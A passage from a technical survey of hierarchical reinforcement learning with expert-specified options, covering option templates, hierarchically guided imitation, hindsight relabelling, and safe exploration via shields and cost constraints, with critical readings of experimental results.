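The ratio for the gem is about 234 to 1, but the two methods solved different problems. Andreas and colleagues trained one agent on ten crafting tasks together, without pseudo-rewards or any way to ask for tools. If the gem accounted for a tenth of the 3 million episodes, its share would be 300,000, still about 23 times the number for templates. This estimate is crude because their training did not sample all tasks equally, but it suggests that the advantage is real and that a good part of the 234 to 1 ratio comes from the choice of comparison. The expert who wrote the templates also supplied far more information than a list of names.

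A closer comparison is option-value iteration, in which the agent learned the subtasks from the bottom up and then learned to use them. The agent with templates earned a higher average reward at every level. Dutta and colleagues suggest that a bottom-up agent has to learn with options that sometimes fail, which confuses its training.

This is plausible, but the same difference also affects the scores. While learning to get the gem, the template agent received a perfect axe whenever it requested one, whereas the bottom-up agent had to make its own. The published curves show each subtask's reward separately, not how often the finished agent gets the gem with every jump removed. Failures could add up, because getting the gem takes five learned policies. If each worked 80% of the time, all five would work in only about a third of attempts (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), unless the agent could retry after a failure.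 At 99% each, the figure would be 95%.

### Results in block stacking

The second experiment used a simulated robot arm that has to stack coloured blocks in a given order. It receives a reward for each block at its goal position. At the upper level, the agent has a "place this block at its goal" template for each block. At the lower level, it has "reach the block", "pick it up and go to the goal", "release it and lift", and "do nothing".

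The simulator does not allow jumps here, so Dutta and colleagues wrote simple feedback controllers, programs that repeatedly measure the remaining distance to a target and move the arm to reduce it. While a controller runs, the agent waits and observes only the result. The agent later replaces the controller for "place this block" with its own policy, but that policy chooses among lower-level controllers, which the agent never replaces. In this report's terms, the lowest-level controllers are code skills. The arm never has to learn to grasp, although the method is named after teaching infants to grasp.

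The agent learned to stack three blocks in about 450,000 steps and four blocks in about 600,000. By Dutta and colleagues' count, the earlier method in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) took 350 million and 800 million. But that method had to learn much more. Fifty times a second, its agent chose how to move the gripper in three dimensions and how far apart to hold the fingers. Without demonstrations, it never stacked even two blocks, because random movements almost never result in a grasp. The controllers remove this difficulty, so the ratio of nearly 800 to 1 for three blocks is weak evidence of the value of learning from the top down.

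Both methods used demonstrations, so their use doesn't explain the gap. Nair and colleagues recorded 100 in virtual reality, after rejecting more than half of their attempts, mostly because the tower fell over when they let go of a block. Dutta and colleagues also used demonstrations to speed up learning, but don't say how many. Nair and colleagues' task was easier in one respect, because the bottom block started in position and a three-block tower required only two placements.

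Dutta and colleagues also tested an agent with the lower-level controllers but no upper level. With the same training settings and twice as many steps, it got only the bottom block into position. This is because stacking three blocks takes nine correct choices in a row from about ten lower-level options. At the upper level, it takes three choices from three templates, which an agent choosing at random gets right once in 27 tries. The agent can then learn each placement separately, as a sequence of three choices.

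This is good evidence that an intermediate level helps, but it doesn't test the order of learning. Although Dutta and colleagues labelled this agent "bottom-up" in their conference talk, it had no intermediate options to learn. Testing the order would require a second agent that is given the same "place this block" subtasks and learns them before it learns to combine them.

Dutta and colleagues also compared their agent with Hindsight Actor Critic, a method in which both levels learn. To make the comparison fairer, they counted only the steps that its upper level needed. Hindsight Actor Critic had an average reward of 0.138 after 6.7 million steps, while their agent reached 1 after 450,000. But the upper level of Hindsight Actor Critic had to work with a lower level that was still learning, whereas their agent's controllers worked from the start.

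### Earlier evidence that skipping ahead helps

Nair and colleagues also trained an agent to stack blocks, but theirs did learn motor control. They let it skip parts of the task by starting some training episodes from states in the middle of a demonstration, with part of the tower already built. When the only reward was for a complete tower of four blocks, this raised success from 1% to 54%. For six blocks, with a reward for each block in place, success rose from 4% to 32%, though the six-block figures come from single runs. With three blocks, starting partway through lowered success from 99% to 89%. Nair and colleagues suggest that this method gives the agent too much experience of the later stages and leads the agent to overestimate the value of states.

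The stacking environment comes from *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019), whose agent learned to stack three blocks without demonstrations. The agent first practised moving blocks around the table, then trained with a random number of blocks already stacked, and finally attempted the whole task. It also received a bonus for reaching states it could not predict, and it treated failed attempts as successes at whatever they had achieved. With all these aids and a reward only for the complete stack, it succeeded 95% of the time. Without the staged training, no version of the agent could stack even two blocks.

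In both cases the designer decided where the agent should start, whereas a template lets the agent decide when to skip ahead. With either approach, the agent experiences the later parts of a task before it can do the earlier ones. These results give better evidence than the controllers do that this can work when motor control has to be learned, but they also show that it can do harm on tasks the agent could have learned anyway.

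### Results in simulated football

The third experiment used Google's football simulator, where the agent controlled all eleven players on a team against a built-in opponent set to one of three difficulties. It received a reward of 1 for each goal. At the upper level, it chose between "defend" and "attack and score". At the lower level, it learned to attack by choosing among "keep possession", "charge at the goal" and "shoot".

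All of these started as handwritten routines. To keep possession, for example, the player with the ball moves towards free space. If there is none, the player passes to the teammate with the fewest nearby opponents who could intercept. "Defend" copies the game's own defensive play. The agent replaced only the attacking routine, and its replacement still relied on the three handwritten parts.

Dutta and colleagues report the following average goal differences. The agent without an upper level chose directly among the handwritten parts. The results for IMPALA and DQN, two general methods for training neural networks by reinforcement learning, come from the team that built the simulator:

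| | Players controlled | Steps | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option templates | 11 | 2.1 million | 5.79 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| No upper level | 11 | 4.2 million | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| IMPALA | 1 | 500 million | 5.14 | −0.36 | −0.47 |
| DQN | 1 | 500 million | 8.16 | 2.01 | 0.27 |

DQN beat the templates by more than two goals at the easy level. Dutta and colleagues describe their result there as similar to the others, which is fair for IMPALA but understates DQN's lead. At the medium and hard levels, the templates did better, with less than a hundredth of the steps.

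The comparison is hard to interpret because the agents controlled different numbers of players. Dutta and colleagues argue that controlling eleven players is harder because there are many more combinations of actions. That would be true of an agent that chose among the simulator's 19 actions for each player. But theirs chose among a handful of team routines that already handled passing and running, so controlling the whole team may have been an advantage. The one-player agents also had to learn how to play using only the basic actions.

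The agent learned something beyond what the experts wrote. Dutta and colleagues report that simply combining the handwritten "defend" and "attack and score" routines gave worse results than either agent that learned to combine routines. Both learning agents had the same handwritten parts, so the gap between them again suggests that the upper level is useful.

Only one of the three experiments, the crafting game, tests the whole method, in which learned behaviour eventually replaces every jump. The other two show how to combine handwritten skills efficiently when there are too many skills to try every sequence of them.

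### Replacing the jump outside a simulator

A jump is easy to program in a grid world, but a real robot can't suddenly have a block in its gripper. Dutta and colleagues conceded in their talk that the template is "sometimes inelegant in practice". They suggest training in simulation and then moving the finished policy to a robot, or replacing the jump with something physical.

One replacement is a temporary aid, such as Velcro on the robot's gripper and on the blocks. The robot could then learn what to do with a block in its hand before it can grasp properly, and practise grasping once the Velcro is gone. The aid has to leave the robot in states it could reach without help. A block stuck to the outside of the gripper counts as held, but a bare gripper could never hold it that way, so a policy that had learned to stack from this position would be useless without the Velcro. In their review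 of the infant studies, van den Berg and Gredebäck raise the related concern that an infant whose toy sticks to the mitten doesn't get the touch feedback of a normal grasp, and so may not learn to reach as effectively.

The other replacement is a handwritten controller, as in stacking and football. Even a slow, clumsy routine for picking up a block is enough to show the agent that picking up blocks is worthwhile, and the agent can then learn a better one. Unlike a jump, though, the controller has to carry out the whole movement, which takes time and can break things on a real robot. Someone also has to write it, so it is no longer enough for the expert to state where an option starts and ends. Whether this is worth the effort depends on the value of each episode it saves.

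Unlike a jump, a controller performs the behaviour, so it uses up materials, takes time and leaves the robot where the movement ends. The expert therefore doesn't have to list every side effect, which can be hard. A working controller also shows that the subgoal can be reached, at least from the states in which someone has tested it.

Dutta and colleagues ran all three of their experiments in simulation. They mentioned the robot arm with mittens in their talk as a possibility, but had not tried it.

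### Later work

The same talk previewed a follow-up on a different problem, which is that an agent playing from images has to learn what is on the screen as well as what to do. The follow-up supplies a simple program that chooses actions from the coordinates of the agent and its goal, so that the neural network's training can focus on finding those coordinates in the image. In Pac-Man, Dutta and colleagues reported a success rate of 99.4% after 50 training episodes, compared with 84.9% after 50,000 for an ordinary neural network. The program is again a temporary stand-in for something the agent has not yet learned, but the follow-up does not use option templates or jumps, so it adds no evidence about the top-down order.

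The algorithms of Drappo and colleagues (2024) and Jonsson and colleagues (2026) also learn two interdependent levels, but without jumps. Both have guarantees, which Dutta and colleagues' method lacks, but those guarantees help little on a single long task whose important states the agent's early policies never reach. A jump can put the agent in those states from the first episode. Jumps are therefore still worth trying on such a task if the simulator can set its own state, and if the expert writes the side effects into each jump and tests the finished agent without any jumps.

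## Training the low-level policies under an expert's choice of subgoals

Someone who can't move the agent straight to the end of an option can still tell it which option to try next. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang et al., 2018) presents a training method based on this idea, in which a person chooses the subgoals and the agent learns to reach them by reinforcement learning. This suits tasks that the person understands but can't perform. For example, a warehouse worker knows that the robot should pick up the parcel before it goes to the office, but not what commands to send to its motors.

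### What the expert has to answer

Le and colleagues call each request to the expert a query. After the parcel robot has made an attempt, it could ask the expert to do any of the following:

- Label the subgoals. For each state in which the robot chose an option, the expert names a good one, such as "take parcel" when the robot is in the storeroom with an empty hand.
- Label the primitive actions. For every step of one option, the expert names a good primitive action.
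- Inspect. The expert answers only "pass" or "fail", either for one subgoal or for the whole task.

Inspection is usually the least work, because the expert only has to look at where the robot ended up. Labelling actions takes more time for longer attempts, and the expert has to know how to do the task.

The labels are for states that the robot itself reached. This comes from an older method, DAgger. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that DAgger collects expert labels on the learner's own states and then retrains the policy. A robot that drops parcels needs these labels because a competent expert's demonstrations would never show what to do when a parcel is lying in the corridor.

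Le and colleagues' first method, hg-DAgger (for "hierarchically guided"), uses all three queries and no reinforcement learning. If the whole task fails, the expert labels the subgoals, then labels primitive actions only for options that the agent chose correctly but carried out badly. (HG-DAgger, with capitals, is a different method, in which a human takes over when the policy struggles.) Their second method, the hybrid hg-DAgger/Q, trains the low-level policies with Q-learning instead of action labels.

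### The hybrid algorithm

Each episode goes as follows:

1. Run. The high-level policy picks the subgoals and the low-level policies pick the primitive actions, some of them at random, until the episode is over. The low-level policies learn from stored experience as they go.
2. Inspect. The expert says whether the whole task succeeded. If it did, the agent stores the experience from every option it ran, and the expert has nothing more to do.
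3. Label the subgoals, but only after a failure. The expert names a good subgoal for each state in which the agent chose one.
4. Store experience up to the first wrong subgoal. The agent goes through the episode in order and keeps each option's experience as long as its choice matches the expert's. At the first mismatch, it discards the rest.
5. Retrain the high-level policy on all the subgoal labels so far.

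Suppose the robot chose "take parcel", "pass door", "take parcel" and "place parcel", and the expert would have chosen "place parcel" third. The robot keeps the experience from the first two options and discards the other two, though it still learns from all four labels. If it chose "take parcel" correctly but failed to grip the parcel, it keeps that experience too, because Q-learning needs examples of what doesn't work.

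Le and colleagues suggest this pseudo-reward for each step of an option:

- 1 if the agent has reached the subgoal;
- −1 if the option has ended without reaching it;
- −κ otherwise, where κ is a small positive number that encourages short routes.

The expert therefore has to supply two tests for each option, one for success and one for whether the option is over.

The longer the option, the smaller the penalty κ has to be. Ignoring discounting, success on step n earns 1 − (n − 1)κ, while failing on the first step earns −1. If (n − 1)κ is more than 2, the agent does better by failing immediately. For an option that takes 101 steps, this happens when κ exceeds 0.02.

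This formula gives a positive reward only once, at the end, so the agent can't collect it repeatedly. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) trained a robot arm to lift a cube. An early version of their reward depended on the cube's current height, so the arm held the cube partway up to collect reward on every step. They fixed this by rewarding only new progress.

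### Why the agent discards experience

Q-learning here trains on random samples of stored experience, so it learns more slowly when most of that experience comes from attempts that could not have succeeded. Suppose an untrained high-level policy calls "open the door" 100 times without the key and once with it. If every attempt lasts equally long, about 99% of the stored steps come from the attempts without the key. A training batch of 128 steps, the size Le and colleagues used, would contain only one or two steps from the useful attempt. With the storage rule, the whole batch would come from the useful attempt, because the expert would have marked the other 100 choices as wrong.

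The rule treats the expert's label as the only right answer, so if two routes through a building are equally good and the agent takes the one the expert didn't choose, the agent discards good experience. Each option is also trained mostly in states where the expert would call it, so some options may need retraining if someone later changes their order.

### The maze

Le and colleagues first tested the hybrid in a maze of rooms arranged four by four, where stepping into lava ended the episode. They generated 2,000 layouts and kept half for testing, so the agent couldn't memorise a route. The target was at least 40 steps away, and the agent had 100 steps to reach it. The five subgoals were to enter the next room to the north, south, east or west, or to go to the target once in the same room. Each took about five steps, and an episode needed about ten to twelve subgoals. The expert was a program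 that had already calculated the best route through each maze.

Le and colleagues compared the hybrid with h-DQN, a 2016 method with the same two levels but no expert, so its high-level policy also has to learn from rewards. h-DQN never reached the target. With four choices at each of ten decisions, there are about a million possible sequences (4¹⁰), and few of them lead to the target. They then let h-DQN start halfway along the best route, which leaves about a thousand sequences (4⁵), and its success rate levelled off at 30%. The hybrid quickly overtook h-DQN without any head start.

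With action labels as well, hg-DAgger approached 100% success in fewer than 1,000 episodes. It also needed fewer subgoal labels than the hybrid, which may seem odd, since the subgoals were the same. The reason is that Q-learning takes longer to learn to get through a door. The hybrid's early episodes kept failing inspection, and every failure triggered another round of subgoal labels, even if the agent had chosen each subgoal correctly. The requests tailed off as the low-level policies improved. The hybrid is therefore a good choice when nobody can label the actions, or when action labels cost much more than subgoal labels. (Le and colleagues also proved bounds on the expert's effort, but only for imitation at both levels.)

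### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys, opens doors and dies easily. Le and colleagues used only the first room, which they divided into four subgoals: go to the bottom of the right-hand stairs, get the key, return to the stairs, and open the door. Completing all four takes more than 200 primitive actions. They gave the agent one life per episode. With more lives, it could have picked up the key and then died on purpose to restart at the starting position.

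The expert only had to write down the order of the subgoals once and supply a simple detector for each. A program could then produce all the labels, and the expert didn't need to be able to play the game.

Le and colleagues ran the hybrid 100 times, limiting the low-level policies to 4 million frames. It learned the first two subgoals in 89 runs, the first three in 81, and all four in only a little over half. They gave h-DQN only the first two subgoals, and it failed to master getting the key in every run.

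The high-level policy learned reliably, but the low-level reinforcement learning varied a lot between runs. The ten best runs finished the room in fewer than 2 million samples. Six runs used more than 20,000 subgoal labels each, which would have been a serious problem if a person had been typing them. Judging whether a set of subgoals works will therefore probably take several runs.

The comparison with h-DQN shows that the expert's labels helped a great deal, but not exactly how, because the agent used them both to learn which subgoal to choose and to keep bad experience out of the store. Le and colleagues blame h-DQN's failure largely on "corrupted" stores, but they didn't test the hybrid without the storage rule. The room requires only four decisions, always in the same order, so the high-level policy should soon stop making mistakes, leaving the rule little to discard. The rule probably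 matters more in the maze.

### How agents play the game now

These are results from 2018, when Montezuma's Revenge was one of the hardest games for reinforcement learning. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, solved it with a method called Go-Explore. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached, restores the simulator to one of them, and explores at random from there. It then trains a policy on the best routes it found. This policy averaged 43,791 points, while an average human scores 4,753. When the researchers told the method to keep track of the room, position, level and keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. (The key and the door in the first room are worth 400 points together.)

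*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reached an average of 196,312 points without such hints, again by restoring saved states. The game is still hard for an agent that can't restore saved states. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) trained an agent that discovers its own options as it plays, and it averaged 4,187 points after 200 million frames, a little below the average human.

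Lintunen and Machado object to handwritten subgoals because a method that relies on them is only as general as the subgoals it receives. This is a good objection if the aim is a general agent, but it matters much less for a robot that has to do one job in one warehouse, where nobody can restore a saved state and every attempt takes real time.

In a recent version of the same arrangement, by Nouri and colleagues (November 2026), a person fixes the order of the options and reinforcement learning trains each one. In a four-room grid, their agent had two options, one for walking to a given square and one for crossing a doorway. After about 100,000 training steps, it reached the goal in 55.5% of attempts on layouts it had never seen, compared with 2% for a flat agent after 500,000 steps. However, a person had written a plan for every layout, which the flat agent did not have, so much of the gap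 may come from the plan rather than the options.

Their robot-arm experiment is a closer comparison because the flat agent also received intermediate rewards. The chain of options lifted the cube in 86% of attempts after about 195,000 steps. The flat agent averaged 91%, but it needed about 292,000 steps, and one of its 15 runs never learned the task.

### One option is stuck

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent often learned every subgoal except the last. Le and colleagues attribute this to the length of the option and suggest adding another subgoal partway through it. An option will also appear not to learn if its success test is broken or if the step penalty gives it a higher return for failing quickly, so both are worth checking first.

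Counting failures separately for each option shows which low-level policies most need improvement. Nouri and colleagues' arm failed in 64 of 450 attempts: 20 while reaching for the cube, 38 while grasping it and 6 while lifting it.

### Success rates collapse

An option can also get worse at reaching its subgoal after learning it. Le and colleagues saw unstable success rates for getting the key and opening the door, so they stopped training an option once it had succeeded in more than 90 of its last 100 attempts.

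This rule can stop too early. An option with a true success rate of 85% has about a 6% chance of passing the test in any particular 100 attempts, so it will probably pass by luck eventually. Nouri and colleagues required a robot skill to reach 95% in three consecutive tests of 30 attempts each. The same option would have only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of passing all three. A high threshold also matters because the more options the agent runs in a row, the more likely it is that at least one will fail.

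Sharing one neural network among the options can also cause a collapse. When Le and colleagues tried this, learning a new option damaged the ones the agent had already learned, so they gave each option its own network.

Changing a subgoal during training causes a different problem, because the stored pseudo-rewards were computed for the old subgoal. Nouri and colleagues raised the cube's target height from 3 to 5 and then to 10 centimetres, and cleared the lifting skill's stored data each time.

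### One option spoils the next

Sometimes every option works when tested on its own, but the task still fails. For example, a robot may open a door and end up facing away from the object it should pick up next. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in simulated household tasks. The robot's skills for moving to an object, picking things up, putting them down and opening doors worked 77–100% of the time from clean starting positions. When the robot had to use them in sequence, it completed only 19.5% of the planned steps on average. These skills were learned by imitation, but options trained by reinforcement learning can fail in the same way.

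Comparing each option's success rate on its own with its success rate within the whole task can reveal this problem. One remedy is to make an option's success test also require what the next option needs. Rui and colleagues changed the test for "move to" so that the object had to be within arm's reach, and the robot then managed to turn on a radio. But most failures remained, because the robot often couldn't get from its awkward position to a state that would pass the test.

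Training each option from the states in which the previous one ends therefore helps. Nouri and colleagues saved the simulator's state whenever a skill succeeded and started the next skill's training from those states. Each skill's success rate in the full sequence was within three percentage points of its rate alone. Options get some of this practice automatically in Le and colleagues' hybrid, which always runs them in sequence, and in Dutta and colleagues' top-down training. However, the pseudo-reward is still 1 for any success, even one that ends in a poor starting state for the next option.

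In *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) instead trained the earlier option to end in states that suit the next one. They argue that otherwise each further option in the chain has to handle a wider range of starting states.

### Learning from failed attempts

Most early attempts at an option fail, and the agent learns little from them. Hindsight experience replay, a method from 2017, helps the agent learn more from these failures. Suppose a robot arm has to move its gripper to point A but moves it to point B instead. The attempt still shows how to reach B, so the agent stores it a second time with B as the goal and recalculates the rewards. Because the policy receives the goal as an input, what it learns about reaching B can later help it reach A.

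*Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (Romio, da Silva and Melchiades, 2026) applied hindsight experience replay to agents that learn their own options, without an expert. It worked immediately for moving the gripper but not for moving a box. If the arm never touches the box, the box ends where it began, so the relabelled goal was already met at the start and the agent learns nothing from it.

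They therefore added a second kind of relabelling, which pretends that the box had been at a place the gripper later reached. This rewards the agent for moving its gripper to the box. With four options, the average success rates were:

| Task | No relabelling | Relabelled goals | Relabelled goals and box positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper | 0% | 100% | not needed |
| Push a box | 11% | 11% | 90% |
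| Slide a box | 35% | 24% | 76% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 7% | 13% | 42% |

The box started in the same place in every episode of a training run, so an agent that pushes it successfully 90% of the time might do much worse if the box started somewhere else. The options may not have contributed much. Agents with two, four and eight options did about equally well overall, and Romio and colleagues didn't test an agent without options.

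The same trick could work with expert-specified subgoals. In Le and colleagues' maze, an agent that was supposed to go north but went through the east door received a negative pseudo-reward. It could also have stored the attempt as a success for "east". Neither group tried this, and it would partly undo the storage rule, because "east" would gain experience from rooms where the expert wouldn't have chosen it. That is probably harmless in a maze, where the rooms are similar, but in Montezuma's Revenge it could fill an option's store with experience from situations that never arise on the way to the door.

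If the subgoals are sentences, something has to work out what a failed attempt did achieve. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to describe the task that the robot actually accomplished in a failed attempt, such as putting a different object in the bowl.

But the agent should keep the original record as well as the relabelled one. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that an agent that only imitates relabelled attempts never learns what its actions failed to achieve. An agent that stores both learns that the east door leads east and that it doesn't lead north.

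## Keeping exploration safe while options are learned

An agent that learns by trial and error can do damage long before it learns anything useful. Safe exploration means limiting the harm an agent does during training as well as the harm its finished policy would do. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that an agent may perform poorly while it learns but has to stay safe in every training episode.

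Small risks at each step add up over training. If every step carries an independent 0.1% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Cutting the per-step risk tenfold, to 0.01%, lowers this to 9.5%, but about 95 of 1,000 training episodes of that length would still contain an accident. Reducing the expected number to one would require a per-step risk of about one in a million. A large percentage cut in accidents can therefore still leave too many, depending on how long the agent trains and how bad each accident is.

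### What options can prevent

Options offer several places to build in protection:

- The start condition can make an option unavailable in dangerous states. The parcel robot, for example, could be unable to start "pass door" while someone is standing in the doorway.
- The termination condition can stop the option when danger appears, such as when a person walks into the doorway.
- A trusted fallback controller can take over when no other option is safe.
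- The high-level policy can avoid risky subgoals, such as a desk at the top of the stairs.

None of these controls the primitive actions that the agent tries while learning an option. A robot learning "take parcel" may start from a safe position and then swing its arm into the shelf. The termination condition can't prevent the collision, because it only checks states that the robot has already reached. If barring the robot from dangerous places halves the 0.1% per-step hazard, the chance of an accident in 1,000 steps is still 39%.

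Code skills largely avoid this problem, because someone can test their behaviour before training begins.

### Driving with handwritten manoeuvres

De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, took this approach to simulated driving. Their agent drove one car on a three-lane highway, among other cars that followed fixed rules. They wrote the following options:

| Option | What it does | When it may start | When it stops |
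|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up, slow down | Changes speed by a fixed step of 2 m/s | If the new speed is safe | At the new speed, or once that speed is unsafe |
| Change lane left, right | Moves to the centre of the next lane in about five seconds | If the new position is safe and the car is doing at least 3 m/s | In the new lane, or once the move is unsafe or the car too slow |
| Maintain | Keeps the current speed and position | If this is safe | After one time step |
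| Emergency | Brakes as hard as the safety limits allow and tries to stay in position | Always | After one time step |

"Safe" here refers to a braking rule. If one car follows another at a distance x, the rule requires

min(x, x + v_L²/2b − v_F²/2b) > minimum safe distance

where v_L is the leader's speed, v_F is the follower's speed and b is the hardest that either car can brake. A car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so the rule leaves enough room for both cars to brake to a standstill.

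For example, suppose the agent is driving at 30 m/s behind a car doing 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and a minimum distance of 5 metres. The stopping distances are 90 and 40 metres, so the gap must be more than 90 − 40 + 5 = 55 metres. Speeding up to 32 m/s would require a gap of more than 67.4 metres. With a gap of 60 metres, the agent may therefore keep its speed, but "speed up" is unavailable.

The program applies this test before an option starts and again at every time step. The test assumes that the agent's car jumps to its target while every other car stays where it is. This is crude for a five-second lane change, so the repeated checks matter. If another car moves into the gap, the lane change stops and the agent has to choose again. The emergency option is always available, so the agent never runs out of choices.

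Three kinds of agent were trained with options. One ran a single option at a time, and another ran a speed option and a lane option together. The third, the hybrid, chose lane options but set its speed directly. A baseline agent had no options and learned to set both its speed and its position in the road. The braking rule limited this agent's actions too.

No trained policy, including the baseline, crashed during or after training, so the options can't explain the lack of crashes. The shared limits probably do, although De Cooman and Suykens did not check this by training an agent without them.

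The limits apply directly to exploration. When the hybrid agent sets its speed, its neural network outputs a number between −1 and 1, and random noise varies this number within that range. The program then rescales the range to the speeds that are safe at that moment, so the agent only tries speeds that the rule permits. This lets the agent experiment safely with part of its low-level behaviour, which it could not do with start and termination conditions alone.

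The options improved the driving. Over ten training runs, the hybrid agent earned the highest average reward and varied least between runs. Its lane changes consistently took about five seconds, while the baseline's were often abrupt. The agent with single options learned much more slowly and may not have finished learning.

In tests on light to heavy traffic, the best policy of each kind beat a cautious rule-based driver. The learned policies performed similarly, although the hybrid and the baseline did somewhat better in traffic denser than any in training. The reason to use these options is therefore that they make driving smoother and more predictable and let a passenger see which manoeuvre the car is carrying out.

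### Shielding whole options

A shield is a program that monitors the environment and stops the agent from taking actions that would break a formal safety rule. The agent still learns from the remaining actions. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the theory of shielding is well developed, but few reinforcement learning studies have used shields.

A shield that checks only the next step can react too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated town. On one map, the agent's car has inertia, modelled as a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last move, whatever the agent chooses. An agent that waits until a pedestrian is in the next square before turning away will hit them 30% of the time. If it starts turning one square earlier, the chance falls to 9%, because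 the car would have to repeat its last move twice in a row to hit them. A shield that checks only the neighbouring squares won't intervene that early.

Their own shield judges whole options. It starts from written rules that give the probability that a single action is safe. An option's safety is the probability that all its steps are safe, averaged over the different ways it might unfold. If an option takes ten steps and each is 99% safe, the option is about 90% safe. Calculating this exactly would require a model of the environment, so the agent learns it from experience instead. After each step, it moves its estimate towards

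safety of this step × (1 if the option stops here, otherwise the estimated safety of the rest)

The shield then multiplies the high-level policy's probability of choosing each option by that option's estimated safety, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If four options are equally likely and one has an estimated safety of 10% while the others have 100%, the chance of choosing the risky one falls from 25% to about 3%.

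This makes the agent choose risky options less often but doesn't rule them out. Because of the rescaling, if all four options are 10% safe, each keeps its 25% chance of being chosen. The shield can only steer the agent towards a safer option if one exists, so a designer should include something like an emergency stop. This experiment did not have one, as each of its four options drove to the next intersection in one direction.

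Ascari and colleagues counted violations, meaning that the agent drove at a pedestrian or into a forbidden zone, over 500,000 steps of training. They tried learning the safety estimates during training and learning them beforehand. Averaged over ten runs, the option shield had this many fewer violations than the alternatives:

| Map | Compared with | Estimates learned during training | Estimates learned beforehand |
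|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options without protection | 87% fewer | Almost none left |
| Large | Options with a limit on expected violations | 83% fewer | Almost none left |
| Small, with inertia | Shield for single steps | 75% fewer | 98% fewer |
| Small, with inertia | Options with penalties in the reward | 79% fewer | 99% fewer |
| Small, with inertia | Options with a limit on expected violations | 80% fewer | 99% fewer |

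The single-step shield also had few violations on the large map, but its agent never learned to reach the goal there.

In tuning runs, the agent with a limit on expected violations had about 770 violations on the large map and 77 on the small one. Cuts of 83% and 80% would leave about 130 and 15, which would be a good result in a simulator but far too dangerous on a real street.

The last column also calls for caution, because its totals apparently leave out any violations from when the agent learned the estimates beforehand. To learn them, the agent must already have tried the options, including the dangerous ones. The omission doesn't matter if this early experience comes from a simulator, but if it comes from real streets, the column for estimates learned during training is the better guide.

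The study assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, and its options were ready-made. Using the shield on options the agent is still learning would be harder. An option's safety depends on its low-level policy, so every change to that policy makes the estimate of its safety out of date. An option could still be rated safe for a while after becoming dangerous. Ascari and colleagues leave the safe learning of options to future work.

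### Limits on expected harm

Constrained reinforcement learning assigns a cost to each harmful event, separate from the reward. The agent must maximize its reward while keeping its average total cost per episode below a limit. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising the weight λ while the agent is over the limit and lowering it when the agent is under.

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) applies such a limit to an agent that learns both levels. Every few steps, the high-level policy picks a nearby position as a subgoal, and the low-level policy learns to reach it. The agent chooses these subgoals itself, so they are not expert-named options, but the low-level policy has to experiment in the same way.

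For the high level, the agent learns a cost model that predicts whether a position is safe. With this model alone, the high-level policy learned to pick safe positions that the low-level policy could not easily reach, such as ones behind an obstacle. The researchers therefore added an estimate of the remaining cost in the episode, weighted by λ.

For the low level, the agent learns a second model, which predicts where its next few actions will take it. Training then steers the low-level policy away from actions whose predicted outcomes are dangerous.

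One test used a simulated four-legged robot in a C-shaped maze, with a limit of 25 steps too close to a wall per episode of up to 500 steps. The trained robot reached its goal 88% of the time and averaged 15.2 such steps per episode. The test also gave direct evidence that choosing safe subgoals is not enough. With only safe subgoals and no low-level protection, the robot took more steps too close to a wall, and the number varied more, because it could run into danger on the way to a safe place.

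Two methods without a hierarchy had even lower average costs, 13 and 6.8, but never reached the goal because, according to Gorbov and colleagues, the agents mostly stood still. Similarly, in *HASARD* (2025), a set of vision-based safety tests, agents under strict constraints became so cautious that they earned almost no reward. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that heavy penalties for early violations can trap an agent in poor behaviour. A violation count is therefore hard to interpret without a success rate.

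A limit on average cost can permit harm. Spending 15 steps too close to a wall may be acceptable, but no designer would accept an average of 15 collisions with people. Individual results can also exceed the limit. The robot's average cost was 15.2, with a reported spread of 17.3. If that spread is a standard deviation over the five runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25, because five costs between 0 and 25 with this average can't have a standard deviation above about 14.

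The protection was also weakest at the start. The robot first took 30,000 random steps to gather data for its two models. The cost model then detected only 20–30% of the dangerous states, and it took about 500,000 steps to become reliable. An agent that has to discover what is dangerous will do some harm in the process, which is a good reason to ask the expert to identify hazards as well as subtasks.

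A cost limit can also span several options. The planner in *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (2023) updates a cost budget with the expected cost of each step, so it can choose the next option based on how much of the budget earlier options have used. However, it plans with existing options and does not learn them.

### Safe actions inside a learning option

Some harms are too serious to limit only on average over an episode, so the agent needs a constraint on every step. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) built such constraints into options for groups of simulated cars. The agents learned which option to choose and how to carry it out.

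The constraints use control barrier functions. A barrier function b is positive when the car has room to spare, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. In its simplest form, the constraint is

rate of change of b ≥ −k × b

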